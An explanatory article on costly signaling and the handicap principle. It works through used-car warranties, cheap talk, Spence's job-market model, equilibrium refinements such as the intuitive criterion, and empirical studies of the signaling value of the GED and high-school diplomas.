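# Costly signaling and the handicap principle: when a cost makes a message credible

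## Why would a cost make a claim believable?

Costly signaling makes a claim believable by attaching a cost that is worth bearing only if the claim is true. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to explain how sellers, workers and buyers of insurance show qualities that the other side of a bargain cannot see. Biologists use it to explain why animals that could gain by deceiving each other often don't.

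The standard example is the sale of a used car. The owner knows whether the car is good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer cannot tell by looking. Suppose buyers would pay $9,000 for a known peach and $6,000 for a known lemon, and half the cars for sale are lemons. Every owner says "it's a good car", because every owner wants the higher price. A buyer therefore learns nothing from the claim and offers about $7,500, the average. Kreps and Sobel use this example in their survey of the theory, *Signalling* (1994), and give one solution, which is for the owner of a good car to offer a warranty.

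In this example, the owner is the sender, who knows something and sends a message, and the buyer is the receiver, who acts on the message. The sender's type is the hidden fact that the receiver wants to know. Here it is the car's quality, but it can also be a worker's ability, a chick's hunger or a government's intentions.

### When words are enough

"It's a good car" is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two equally likely. In each cell below, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

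| Sally's type | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, and hard work would make her miserable | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, but she wants the better-paid job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Sally has low ability and hard work would make her miserable. Lying about her ability would put her in a job that demands hard work, so she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her.

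Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so a low-ability Sally wants it too. If Rayco believed the claim "my ability is high", both types would make it, so hearing it would leave the odds at 50-50. Giving Sally the demanding job would then be worth 0.5 to Rayco on average, and giving her the undemanding one 1.5, so Rayco gives her the undemanding job whatever she says. A high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of 2. Different words would not help her, because any that worked would work equally well for a low-ability Sally. Talk therefore carries no information when every type wants the same response.

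Between these extremes, vague claims can be believable even when exact ones are not. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the sender wants to exaggerate slightly. Suppose Sally's ability is anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think she is 5 points better than she is. Exact claims fail because if Rayco subtracts 5 points from whatever she says, she will add 10. But suppose Rayco recognizes only two statements, "below 40" and "40 or above", and takes them to mean 20 and 70, the averages of the two ranges. If Sally's ability is 30, she wants Rayco to think it is 35. Since 35 is closer to 20 than to 70, she truthfully says "below 40". The more she wants to exaggerate, the vaguer her claims have to be to remain believable, until Rayco can learn nothing from them.

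The cost of a signal matters when people's interests conflict, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most of their information through ordinary talk and less of it through costly signals.

### The credibility condition

Let B be what a sender gains from being believed, compared with not being believed, and let C be the expected cost of sending the signal. The signal is credible if

B_honest ≥ C_honest and B_dishonest ≤ C_dishonest.

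For a cost to make a claim believable, being believed must be worth that cost to an honest sender but not to a dishonest one. A costly signal is an observable action that the sender chooses and whose net cost differs between types of sender in a way that lets observers tell them apart.

Suppose repairs under the warranty cost the owner $100 a month for a peach and $1,000 a month for a lemon, and leave aside what free repairs are worth to the buyer. Either owner gets $3,000 more if the buyer believes the car is a peach.

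| Length of warranty | Cost to a peach's owner | Cost to a lemon's owner | Who would offer it, if buyers took it as proof of a peach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100 | $1,000 | Both |
| 2 months | $200 | $2,000 | Both |
| 3 months | $300 | $3,000 | The peach's owner; the lemon's owner breaks even |
| 4 months | $400 | $4,000 | Only the peach's owner |

Both owners gain the same amount from the signal, but it costs the dishonest owner more. This difference is called differential cost. The warranty proves something only if it lasts at least three months.

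The condition can also hold when the cost is the same for everyone. In the earlier example where Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, suppose she can pay a non-refundable fee of 1.5 to a third party before Rayco decides. With high ability, she gains 2 from being believed (a payoff of 2 instead of 0), so the fee is worth paying. With low ability, she gains only 1 (a payoff of 2 instead of 1), so it isn't. This is differential benefit, where all senders face the same cost but honest ones gain more from being believed.

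If the fee is cut to 0.8, it stops working. Both types would pay it if paying persuaded Rayco, so paying cannot persuade Rayco, who would be back at even odds. A fee cannot separate the two types if it is the same for everyone and everyone finds it worth paying. Even a $10,000 fee keeps no one out if being believed is worth $50,000 to every applicant.

Economists often state the requirement only as a difference in cost between senders. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) made it his "critical assumption" that education costs able workers less, since otherwise everyone would invest in it alike. In his model, an employer offers the same wage to everyone with the same credentials, so workers gain equally from a credential and can differ only in what it costs them.

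In nature, senders may differ in both the cost and the benefit of signaling. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that begging may cost a hungry chick more than a well-fed one, because it has less energy to spare, and still benefit it overall because food is worth so much more to it. Suppose the hungry chick gains 10 from begging at a cost of 6, while the well-fed one would gain 2 at a cost of 3. Only the hungry chick gains more than it loses, so the signal is credible even though it costs the honest sender twice as much. Credibility depends on how each sender's gain compares with its own cost, and comparing costs across senders can mislead.

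Many signals, such as begging, also vary in strength. Each sender strengthens its signal until the cost of a little more would equal the benefit. According to Chisausky and colleagues, the signal is honest if that point differs for each type of sender.

### Separating, pooling and the price of a lie

An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. Peaches, for example, come with a four-month warranty and sell for $9,000, while lemons come with none and sell for $6,000. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. If the law capped warranties at one month, for instance, every owner might offer a one-month warranty. Cars would then sell for $7,500, and a lemon's owner would keep $6,500 after repairs,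 which is more than the $6,000 that a car without a warranty would fetch. Kreps and Sobel add that some types can pool while others separate.

The credibility condition makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Farrell and Rabin note that receivers can always treat cheap talk as noise. Receivers may ignore costly signals too. If buyers infer nothing from a warranty, no owner has a reason to offer one, and every car sells for $7,500.

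Game theorists have tried to rule out such outcomes. One test is the "intuitive criterion" that Kreps and Sobel set out. In this example, a lemon's owner who offered a four-month warranty would get at most $5,000, less than the $7,500 available by staying quiet, while a peach's owner could get $8,600. A buyer who sees the offer should therefore conclude that the car is a peach, and once buyers reason this way, the pool can't last. Critics reply that if the pool is suspect, nobody can assume the $7,500 that the test uses for comparison.

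The separating case involves two costs. The equilibrium cost is what honest senders pay when the system is working, here $400. The cost of lying is what a dishonest sender would pay to send the signal, here $4,000. The cost of lying keeps the signal honest, even though no lemon's owner ever pays it. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that equilibrium costs are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The condition supports this, since C_honest can be zero. An observer who measures only what honest senders spend therefore misses the cost that keeps them honest.

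So far the informed party has moved first. Buyers could instead post a menu, such as "$9,000 with four months' warranty or $6,000 with none", and let owners choose. This is called screening, in which the receiver uses a test or a menu of offers to make types reveal themselves. Whether the menu sorts the owners depends on the same inequalities.

### Four sources of credibility

By costly signals, most people mean signals that impose a cost on every sender, honest or not. Sally's fee is an example of such a cost. The drawback is that honest senders must bear it too.

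A penalty that falls only on liars avoids this. Chisausky and colleagues cite paper wasps, whose broken facial markings indicate fighting ability. The markings probably take very few resources to grow, but other wasps are more aggressive toward a weak wasp with a strong wasp's face. The warranty comes close, since most of its cost falls on the owners of lemons, and so does a deposit that a person forfeits if a promise proves false. These penalties depend on detection, because C is an *expected* cost. If the courts catch only one liar in five, a $10,000 fine for misdescribing a car has an expected cost of $2,000, which will not stop a seller who stands to gain $3,000 from the lie.

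An index, by contrast, is an observable trait that the sender cannot alter or fake. A spider that shakes its web to warn off a rival reveals its weight, because heavier spiders shake the web harder and every spider shakes as hard as it can.

True indices are rarer than they seem. Biologists have long treated the depth of a red deer's roar as an index of fighting ability, because a deep roar goes with a long neck, a long neck with a large body, and a large body with strength. Chisausky and colleagues object that a stag could grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. The longer neck would probably harm the stag so much in other ways that the bluff would not be worth it, so the roar belongs among the signals that the cost of lying keeps honest. In their view, only a display that directly reveals a quality is unfakable for a reason other than cost. A dance that demands great agility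 is an index of agility, but not of skill at finding food, even if the two tend to go together.

The remaining source is evidence that the receiver can check. In the used-car story, the owner has none to offer. If a mechanic whom the buyer trusts can inspect the car, the problem mostly goes away, because the owner of a lemon cannot get a clean report, whatever the price of an inspection. Kreps and Sobel allow for this in their general model by letting the set of available signals depend on the sender's type. Such evidence can be credible without any difference in costs, as long as the receiver can rely on the check. If inspections are cheap, an owner's refusal to allow one is also informative.

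### Where the idea came from

The economist Thorstein Veblen described much of this in 1899 without the formal condition. He argued that wealth earns esteem only when other people see evidence of it, through conspicuous leisure or conspicuous consumption. Both work through waste. "In order to be reputable it must be wasteful," he wrote in *The Theory of the Leisure Class*. By waste he meant spending that does not serve human well-being on the whole, not spending that is a mistake for the spender. He thought display mattered most among strangers, who can't rely on gossip. For example, journeymen printers moved often from town to town and spent freely on drinks with new acquaintances. But he also observed that no class, however poor, gives up display entirely. If so, only the amount spent can distinguish richer people from poorer ones, and Veblen did not work out at what amount imitation stops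 being worthwhile.

The political scientist Robert Jervis came closer in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states read one another. He distinguished signals from indices. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, signals were statements of intent made "on the cheap", and indices were evidence too costly, or too much a part of the actor's basic make-up, to fake. Snyder equates these with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed both words three years later but defined them differently. His signals are characteristics that a job applicant can change at some cost, such as education, and his indices are those the applicant cannot change, such as age. An expensive mobilization of troops would therefore be an index for Jervis and a signal for Spence. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi, working independently of the economists, proposed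 that a peacock's train is a reliable advertisement because it is a burden to the bird.

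## How does education signal ability in Spence's model?

Spence's 1973 model starts with an employer who has to hire people before learning how productive they are. The job may take months to master, and a contract may fix the wage in the meantime, so Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. A reputation for honesty would help applicants, but most people look for work too rarely to build one. In the model, a signal's cost makes it credible instead.

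In Spence's example, low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Anyone can get any amount of education, y, which costs a low-ability worker y and a high-ability worker only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive here, so nobody would get any if employers could see ability directly.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* units of education has high ability and everyone else has low ability. The employer pays people what it expects them to produce, so the wage is 2 at or above y* and 1 below it. Education short of y* adds cost without raising the wage, and so does any education beyond y*. Each worker therefore chooses either zero or exactly y*.

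Low-ability workers choose zero if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

High-ability workers choose y* if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

The employer's beliefs are correct when both conditions hold, which requires a threshold y* between 1 and 2. This is the same credibility condition as before, since being believed raises anyone's wage by 1, and that gain must fall between the honest sender's cost, y*/2, and the dishonest sender's cost, y*.

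The table gives what each worker would keep after paying for the education. A worker with no education keeps 1.

| Threshold y* | Low-ability worker keeps | High-ability worker keeps | Who gets the education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | High-ability workers only |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | High-ability workers only |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.05 | High-ability workers only |
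| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

Spence describes the market as a loop. The employer's beliefs determine the wage for each level of education, and the wages determine how much education workers get. After hiring them, the employer learns how productive workers with each level of education are, and keeps or revises the beliefs before the next applicants arrive. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this new information confirms. Workers can sustain it without thinking of themselves as signaling, as long as they choose the level of education that gives them the highest wage net of its cost.

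With a threshold of 1.5, the employer sees what it expected and has no reason to change its beliefs. Thresholds outside the range don't last. Suppose half of all workers have low ability and the employer starts with a threshold of 0.8. Everyone gets 0.8 units, and the employer discovers that these workers produce 1.5 on average instead of 2. If it cuts their wage to 1.5, low-ability workers give up on education because they would keep only 0.7, while high-ability workers continue and keep 1.1. The employer then finds that everyone with 0.8 units produces 2, so it raises the wage back to 2 and the low-ability workers return, which means its beliefs never settle.

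### Many equilibria, some of them useless

At any threshold between 1 and 2, workers' choices confirm the employer's beliefs, so the model has infinitely many separating equilibria. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1. High-ability workers meet either threshold only because the employer expects them to, though it would look like an ordinary job requirement to an outsider.

Workers can also pool at zero education. Let q1 be the share of workers with low ability, so that the average worker produces 2 − q1. Suppose the employer pays that average to anyone below the threshold y* and 2 to anyone who reaches it. Reaching the threshold then raises a worker's wage by only q1. If y* is above 2q1, this isn't worthwhile even for high-ability workers, so nobody gets any education. With q1 = 0.5, any threshold above 1 has this effect. Because no educated worker ever applies, the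 employer gets no data that could contradict its belief about educated workers, even if that belief is wrong. Spence thought such beliefs could matter a good deal outside the example, because they might drive some groups out of a labor market altogether and leave employers with no experience that could change their minds.

A third possibility is a requirement that everyone meets and that reveals nothing. Suppose the employer thinks that people below the threshold have low ability, and that people at or above it are an ordinary mix. It pays 1 to the former and 2 − q1 to the latter. Low-ability workers will get the education if 2 − q1 − y* > 1, or

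y* < 1 − q1.

With q1 = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, low-ability workers keep 1.1 after the cost of education and high-ability workers keep 1.3. Both would get only 1 without it, so everyone gets 0.4 units of education and the employer learns nothing. The same requirement could persist even if education cost everyone y, although education could then never separate the two groups.

### What signaling costs

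If nobody signals, everyone earns 2 − q1, which is 1.5 when q1 = 0.5. In a separating equilibrium, low-ability workers earn 1, and high-ability workers keep 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5 for every threshold above 1. Both groups would then be better off without signaling. At the edge of the range, where y* = 1, high-ability workers keep 1.5, the same as without signaling, and low-ability workers are still worse off.

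No worker is making a mistake. If just one high-ability worker gave up education, that worker would earn 1. The workers would have to give it up together, and Spence notes that a coalition might profitably do so.

A hundred workers, half of each type, produce 150 whether or not they signal. With a threshold of 1.5, the 50 high-ability workers spend 0.75 each on education, for a total of 37.5, or a quarter of the group's output. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, calls this case "pure signaling". Education redistributes income without adding to it, so its social return is zero even though its private return is high.

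High-ability workers gain from signaling if they are scarce enough that y* < 2q1, which is possible only if q1 is above one half. Suppose 80% of workers have low ability. Without signaling everyone earns 1.2, and with a threshold of 1.1 high-ability workers keep 1.45 after education costs. In a group of 100, the 20 high-ability workers gain 5 in total and the other 80 lose 16.

High-ability workers benefit from signaling only if they are scarce enough, and how scarce depends on how much the costs of education differ. If a unit of education costs low-ability workers a1 and high-ability workers a2, some separating equilibrium benefits the high-ability group only if q1 > a2/a1, where q1 is the low-ability share of all workers. If education costs high-ability workers just 10% less, they must make up less than a tenth of all workers.

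In equilibrium, honest senders bear the cost of the signal, as they did with the used-car warranty, but some high-ability workers fare worse than others. Spence's 1981 paper allows for productive people who find schooling expensive, perhaps because their families are poor. In the original example, a worker who produces 2 but whose education costs y instead of y/2 would not get the required education at any threshold above 1, and would earn about as much as a low-ability worker. Better information about ability would help these people most.

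### When a difference in cost is not enough

Spence called the difference in costs necessary but not sufficient for education to signal ability. In his counterexample, education comes only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. Three units would cost a high-ability worker 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1. One unit would cost a low-ability worker 1, exactly the gain, so the employer can't count on low-ability workers to forgo it. Education still costs high-ability workers half as much, but no available amount falls inside the range that would separate the two groups.

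A signal can also be so expensive that nobody would buy it just to be believed. Spence's example is owning a house when applying for a loan. A person could buy a house to impress a lender, but it would cost far more than they would gain, so lenders can treat home ownership as if it were an index.

### Identical groups with different thresholds

An index, such as sex, can change the value of a signal even if it carries no information by itself. Suppose men and women have the same mix of abilities and the same costs of education, so an employer learns nothing about productivity from an applicant's sex alone. If the employer still keeps separate beliefs about men and women, each group has its own feedback loop. A man's choice of education changes the employer's data about men, and so the wages of later men, but doesn't affect the wages of women.

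Men could therefore settle at a threshold of 1.1 and women at 1.9. Both thresholds are inside the range, so the employer's beliefs about each group are accurate. After the cost of education, high-ability men keep 1.45 and equally able women keep 1.05. The employer doesn't need to be prejudiced for this to continue, and more data won't correct it. Spence calls the disadvantaged group's position a "lower level equilibrium trap".

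The groups could even end up in different kinds of equilibrium. With q1 = 0.5, men might separate at an education level of 1.1 while all women pool at zero and earn 1.5. Education adds nothing to productivity in this model, but an observer who saw educated men earning 2 and uneducated women earning 1.5 might wrongly conclude that a lack of education was keeping women's productivity down. After subtracting the cost of education, high-ability women would keep slightly more than high-ability men, 1.5 against 1.45.

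### Single crossing and the least-cost outcome

A model with this many equilibria predicts very little, and for the next two decades theorists looked for reasons to expect one equilibrium over the others. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) credit In-Koo Cho and David Kreps with the first complete analysis of the model as a game. In their version, workers learn their ability and choose their education, two firms see each worker's education and bid for the worker, and the worker accepts the higher bid.

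Most of this work relies on a property called single crossing. It holds if every higher type strictly prefers to send a stronger signal in return for a better response whenever a lower type is willing to. In Spence's example, a low-ability worker needs a raise of at least 1 to make one more unit of education worthwhile, and a high-ability worker needs only 0.5, so any raise that is enough for the low-ability worker is more than enough for the high-ability worker. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and wages on the vertical axis, where each worker's line joins combinations that the worker likes equally well. The low-ability worker's line is always steeper, so the two lines can cross only once.

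Kreps and Sobel prove for signaling games in general that, under single crossing, a higher type never sends a weaker signal than a lower type in equilibrium. Single crossing still allows pooling and any threshold between 1 and 2. Kreps and Sobel mention lawsuits, and firms that set prices to keep out competitors, as cases where this condition can fail.

The cheapest way to separate the two groups is a threshold of exactly 1. Economists call this the Riley outcome, after John Riley. Low-ability workers get no education and earn 1, while high-ability workers get one unit and keep 1.5. A low-ability worker is indifferent at this point, and theorists assume that the tie goes to staying out. (Spence's strict inequalities exclude this case, which is why a lump of one unit failed in his example.)

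With more groups, each gets just enough education to deter the group below from copying it. Suppose a third group produces 3 and pays y/3 for y units of education. In the Riley outcome, the three groups get 0, 1 and 3 units (Zeng 2025, *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*). The top group needs 3 units because a middle-group worker who copied it would keep 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the same as with 1 unit.

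Competition between employers is one reason to expect the lowest threshold that still separates the two groups. Suppose every employer requires 1.5 units of education and pays 2. A rival could require 1.2 units and pay 1.9. After the cost of education, high-ability workers would keep 1.3 instead of 1.25, so they would move to the rival. Low-ability workers would keep only 0.7 and stay away, and the rival would make a profit of 0.1 on each hire. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the economics prize that Spence shared, Riley showed in 1975 that only the least-cost separating equilibrium survives when employers experiment in this way.

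But it doesn't always survive them. Perri (2011), in *Spence Revisited*, notes that Riley had doubts, and the problem is clear when most workers have high ability. If three quarters of them do, an employer could offer 1.7 to anyone without education. Both groups would accept, since they were keeping only 1 and 1.5 after any education costs, and the employer would profit because the average worker produces 1.75.

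### The intuitive criterion

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), Cho and Kreps asked what a receiver should conclude from a signal that nobody is expected to send. Spence's equilibria depend on the answer. When every employer expects high-ability workers to get 1.5 units of education, for example, those workers don't try 1.1 because employers would take them for low-ability workers.

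Their intuitive criterion, which earlier broke up the pool of used cars, tests any proposed equilibrium in two steps:

1. Take a signal that nobody sends in the equilibrium. Cross out every type that would lose by switching to it, even if the receiver responded in the most favorable way that any belief could justify.
2. Assume the receiver believes that the signal comes from one of the remaining types. If some type would then be sure to do better than in the equilibrium, the equilibrium fails.

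This reasoning rules out the threshold of 1.5, where low-ability workers keep 1 and high-ability workers keep 1.25. With 1.1 units of education, a low-ability worker would keep only 0.9 even at the highest possible wage of 2, less than the 1 they keep now. The employer should therefore conclude that an applicant with 1.1 units has high ability and pay 2. A high-ability worker would then keep 1.45 instead of 1.25 by choosing 1.1 units, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument rules out every threshold above 1.

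Pooling fails too. The calculations below use q1 = 0.5.

| Proposed equilibrium | Low and high types keep | Deviation | Low type would keep, at best | High type would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1.5 | 1 and 1.25 | 1.1 units | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Everyone at zero | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.6 units | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Everyone at 0.4 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 1 unit | 1 | 1.5 |

In each row, the low type would lose from the deviation and the high type would gain. Zeng shows that any deviation between q1 and 2q1 works for the pool at zero. Only the Riley outcome therefore survives, whatever the proportions of the two groups.

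The argument can fail with three or more groups. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that employers can rule out the lowest group only if they see a signal that group wouldn't send even for the top group's wage, but a worker from the middle group who deviates can count only on the middle wage. A stricter test called D1 rules out a group if some other group would strictly gain from every employer response that would make the first group willing to deviate. D1 selects the Riley outcome for any number of groups, and Cho and Sobel (1990) extended that result to a broad class of signaling games with single crossing.

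### An objection and a different test

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that the intuitive criterion doesn't follow the consequences of a switch far enough. In the pool at zero, everyone earns 1.5. If high-ability workers switch to 0.6 units, the employer will realize that anyone still at zero has low ability and will cut that wage to 1. Low-ability workers could keep 1.4 by getting 0.6 units themselves, so they switch as well. With both groups at 0.6, the employer pays the average of 1.5, and high-ability workers keep 1.2, less than the 1.5 they earned in the pool at zero.

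The criterion ruled out low-ability workers because they could keep earning 1.5 by staying at zero education. But they can keep earning 1.5 only if the high-ability workers stay too, and the second step assumes that the high-ability workers leave.

The outcome the criterion selects makes the objection more serious. With q1 = 0.5, it rules out a pool in which everyone keeps 1.5 in favor of an outcome in which low-ability workers keep 1 and high-ability workers keep 1.5. Low-ability workers strictly prefer the pool, and high-ability workers are indifferent. When low-ability workers are rare, both groups strictly prefer the pool. If they make up 1% of the workforce, the pool pays 1.99, but under the criterion the other 99% still each spend 0.5 on education to set themselves apart. The presence of even a few low-ability workers therefore reduces what high-ability workers keep from 2 to 1.5.

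Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, proposed a test that avoids this problem. They interpret an unexpected signal as part of another complete equilibrium, in which everyone has already adjusted. That equilibrium defeats the first if every type that sends the signal in it likes it at least as much as the first, and at least one of those types likes it more. An equilibrium that no other defeats is called undefeated.

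The threshold of 1.5 still fails this test, because high-ability workers choose one unit in the Riley outcome and keep 1.5 instead of 1.25. But the Riley outcome defeats the pool at zero only if high-ability workers earn less than 1.5 in the pool, which happens when they are a minority. With q1 = 0.5, they gain nothing by leaving, so the pool is not defeated. When they are a majority, both groups do better in the pool, and the Riley outcome is defeated instead. If 1% of workers have low ability, for instance, everyone would rather pool at a token 0.01 units than separate at 1. The two tests agree when high-ability workers are a minority and conflict when they are a majority.

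With three groups, more than one equilibrium can be undefeated. In Zeng's example, 35% of workers produce 1, 20% produce 2 and 45% produce 3, and education level y costs them y, y/2 and y/3 respectively. If all three groups pool at zero education, everyone keeps 2.1. If the top two groups instead get enough education to keep the lowest group out, the three groups keep 1, 1.85 and 2.13. Neither outcome defeats the other, because the middle group is better off in the full pool while the top group is better off leaving it. Zeng's own test chooses between them by considering what happens after the top group leaves. Workers who remained at zero would earn only 1.36, so the middle group leaves too. In games like Spence's, this test always selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type.

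Another approach, which goes back to Spence's feedback loop, is to model how employers learn what an unusual signal means. If workers sometimes experiment, employers get data to test their beliefs about every level of education. The results so far differ. Wolitzky describes a learning model by Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg that leads to a stricter test than the intuitive criterion, one that also rules out the pool at zero. Zeng cites an evolutionary model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which the outcome best for high-ability workers always persists, but the Riley outcome may not.

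Some experimental evidence supports the undefeated test. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, studied choices made when a firm knows more than an outside investor. They found that the intuitive criterion predicted these choices poorly and the undefeated test did better. Their setting was not a labor market, but the result suggests that people don't readily follow the chain of inference that the intuitive criterion requires.

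### When sorting is useful

So far sorting has had no value to society, because everyone does the same job. Spence recognized in 1973 that education might offset some of its cost by putting people in the right jobs. Perri works out when this happens, assuming that workers separate at the lowest possible cost and that high-ability workers signal only if they prefer it to pooling.

In one of Perri's examples, high-ability workers produce 2 in a skilled job and low-ability workers produce 1, while anyone produces 1.25 in an unskilled job. Education again costs high-ability workers half as much as low-ability workers. To distinguish themselves, high-ability workers need 0.75 units of education, which costs each of them 0.375 and leaves each with 1.625. The totals for 100 workers are as follows.

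| High-ability workers | Output without signaling | Output with signaling, less education costs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 130 | 136.25 | They signal, and total wealth rises |
| 50 | 150 | 143.75 | They signal, and total wealth falls |
| 70 | 170 | 151.25 | They don't signal |

In this example, signaling is wasteful when high-ability workers make up between 40% and 62.5% of all workers. Below 40%, the benefit of moving many low-ability workers into jobs that suit them better exceeds the cost of education. Above 62.5%, the average wage is high enough that high-ability workers don't separate. Between those shares, they separate to raise their own wages, but part of their gain comes out of other workers' pay. As the benefit of matching people to jobs shrinks toward zero, the example approaches the original model, in which signaling is wasteful whenever it happens.

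A tax on education can reduce the waste, as Spence pointed out in 1981. In the original example with q1 = 0.5, a tax of 1 per unit of education raises the cost of a unit to 2 for low-ability workers, so requiring half a unit is enough to deter them. High-ability workers spend 0.25 on the education itself and 0.5 on the tax, which leaves them with 1.25. If the government divides the revenue equally among all workers, each receives 0.25. High-ability workers then end up with 1.5, as in the Riley outcome, and low-ability workers with 1.25 instead of 1. The tax discourages low-ability workers from imitating high-ability ones, just as extra schooling would, but the revenue is returned to workers instead of being used up.

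All of this depends on how much education adds to productivity, which Spence set at zero for the sake of the example. In a 1981 comparison, he showed that a model in which schooling makes workers more productive can produce the same schooling and salaries as one in which it only sorts them, so we can't tell from schooling and salaries alone how much of the spending on education is waste.

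## Do degrees really work as signals?

Graduates may earn more because education teaches them useful skills, an explanation economists call human capital theory. Suppose everyone in Spence's example started out equally productive, and 1.5 units of education raised anyone's output from 1 to 2. People who find education easy would still get it and earn 2, while people who find it hard would still go without and earn 1.

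| | Uneducated worker produces | The same worker, if educated, would produce | Educated worker produces | The same worker, if uneducated, would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure signaling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pure human capital | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two theories differ only on what workers would have produced with a different education, which nobody observes. Spence describes a third possibility, in which output depends on the job and employers use education to ration a limited number of good jobs. Wages and schooling would look the same then too.

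In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, the economist David Autor imagines taking people of identical ability and sending some of them to college at random. This experiment might not show whether degrees work as signals, because human capital theory and signaling theory both predict that those who went would earn more, either because they learned something or because employers took them for the kind of people who go to college. A better test would give diplomas at random to some members of a group with identical skills, so that any difference in pay would be the value of the signal. Nobody hands out diplomas at random, but an exam's pass mark can have a similar effect among people who score close to it.

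### Same scores, different certificates

The General Educational Development certificate, or GED, is the main second chance for Americans who drop out of high school. Candidates take five tests, and each state may set a pass mark above the national minimum. *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* (Tyler, Murnane and Willett, 2000) compared candidates with similar scores in states with different pass marks. It covered about 80,000 dropouts aged 16 to 21 who took the tests in 1990, and used Social Security records to measure their 1995 earnings.

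New York and Florida required an average of 45 and at least 40 on every test. Many other states required the same average but accepted a lowest score of 35. Someone who averaged 46 but scored 37 on one test would therefore have a GED in Tennessee and not in New York. These are the average 1995 earnings of white candidates:

| Test scores | States with the lower pass mark | New York and Florida | Difference |
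|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two pass marks | $9,628 (GED) | $7,849 (no GED) | $1,779 |
| Above both pass marks | $9,981 (GED) | $9,676 (GED) | $305 |

Candidates in the second row had a GED wherever they lived, so the $305 reflects other differences between the states. Subtracting it leaves a gain of $1,473 a year from the certificate, or about 19%. A second comparison used Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Nebraska, which had an even lower pass mark, and gave a gain of $1,531. A third replaced New York and Florida with other states and gave $907, or about 10%. That figure is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group later retook the tests and passed.

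A GED also lets people go to college, so some of the gain in earnings could come from what they learn there. Tyler and colleagues estimate that very little of it does. The least skilled GED holders had completed fewer than five college credits on average by age 28, about a sixth of a year's study. At a return of 5% per year of college, that would raise their earnings by less than 1%.

Those who can pass need little money or study time to get the certificate. The fee was at most around $50 in most places, and one survey put the median study time at about 20 hours. Less able dropouts would need much longer to prepare, and might find nearly eight hours of tests more unpleasant. Autor points out that employers would not pay more for a GED unless its holders were more productive on average than other dropouts. The result therefore shows that employers treat the certificate as a signal, but it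 does not show whether schooling is productive, since the comparison holds skill constant.

For minority candidates, the three comparisons gave a loss of $1,357, a gain of $231 and a loss of $67, none of them statistically significant. The last two are both compatible with a gain of around $900. Spence's model allows a credential to be worth more to one group than to another equally able group, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that this happened.

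### Conflicting results

Later research on the GED was less favorable to signaling. Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and *Modeling the signaling value of the GED* (Lofstrom and Tyler, 2008) compared Texans who had earned the certificate before the change with others who got the same scores afterward and failed. It found no effect of the certificate on earnings, and some evidence that the old pass mark had been so low for so long that employers put little value on the certificate.

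That would make sense, since employers learn little about someone from a certificate that almost anyone can get. But Texas supplied more than half of the candidates from the four states in the earlier comparison, which found a gain of $1,531. Either Texan employers lost faith in the certificate between the two studies, or the earlier gain came mostly from the other three states, or one of the estimates is wrong.

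*The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that the certificate has minimal value in the labor market. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tyler and colleagues, whose method covers only people who barely passed. They suggest that a GED may matter more to dropouts with weak skills than to those with stronger ones. If so, an average over all GED holders would hide the effect.

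The evidence that ordinary high-school diplomas work as signals is also weak. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compares students who narrowly passed the exit exam required to graduate with students who narrowly failed it. The two groups have nearly the same skills, so a jump in earnings at the pass mark would reveal the value of the diploma itself. The study found little evidence of one. The working-paper version (Martorell and Clark, 2010), which used records from Florida and Texas, could rule out a signaling value above 5% or 6%. The ordinary gap in earnings between people with and without a diploma is larger than that, so most of it must come from something other than the diploma itself.

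Part of the conflict with the GED study may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 36% for the first GED estimate and from about 6% to 33% for the second. A true effect near the bottom of those ranges would be nearly consistent with the diploma study.

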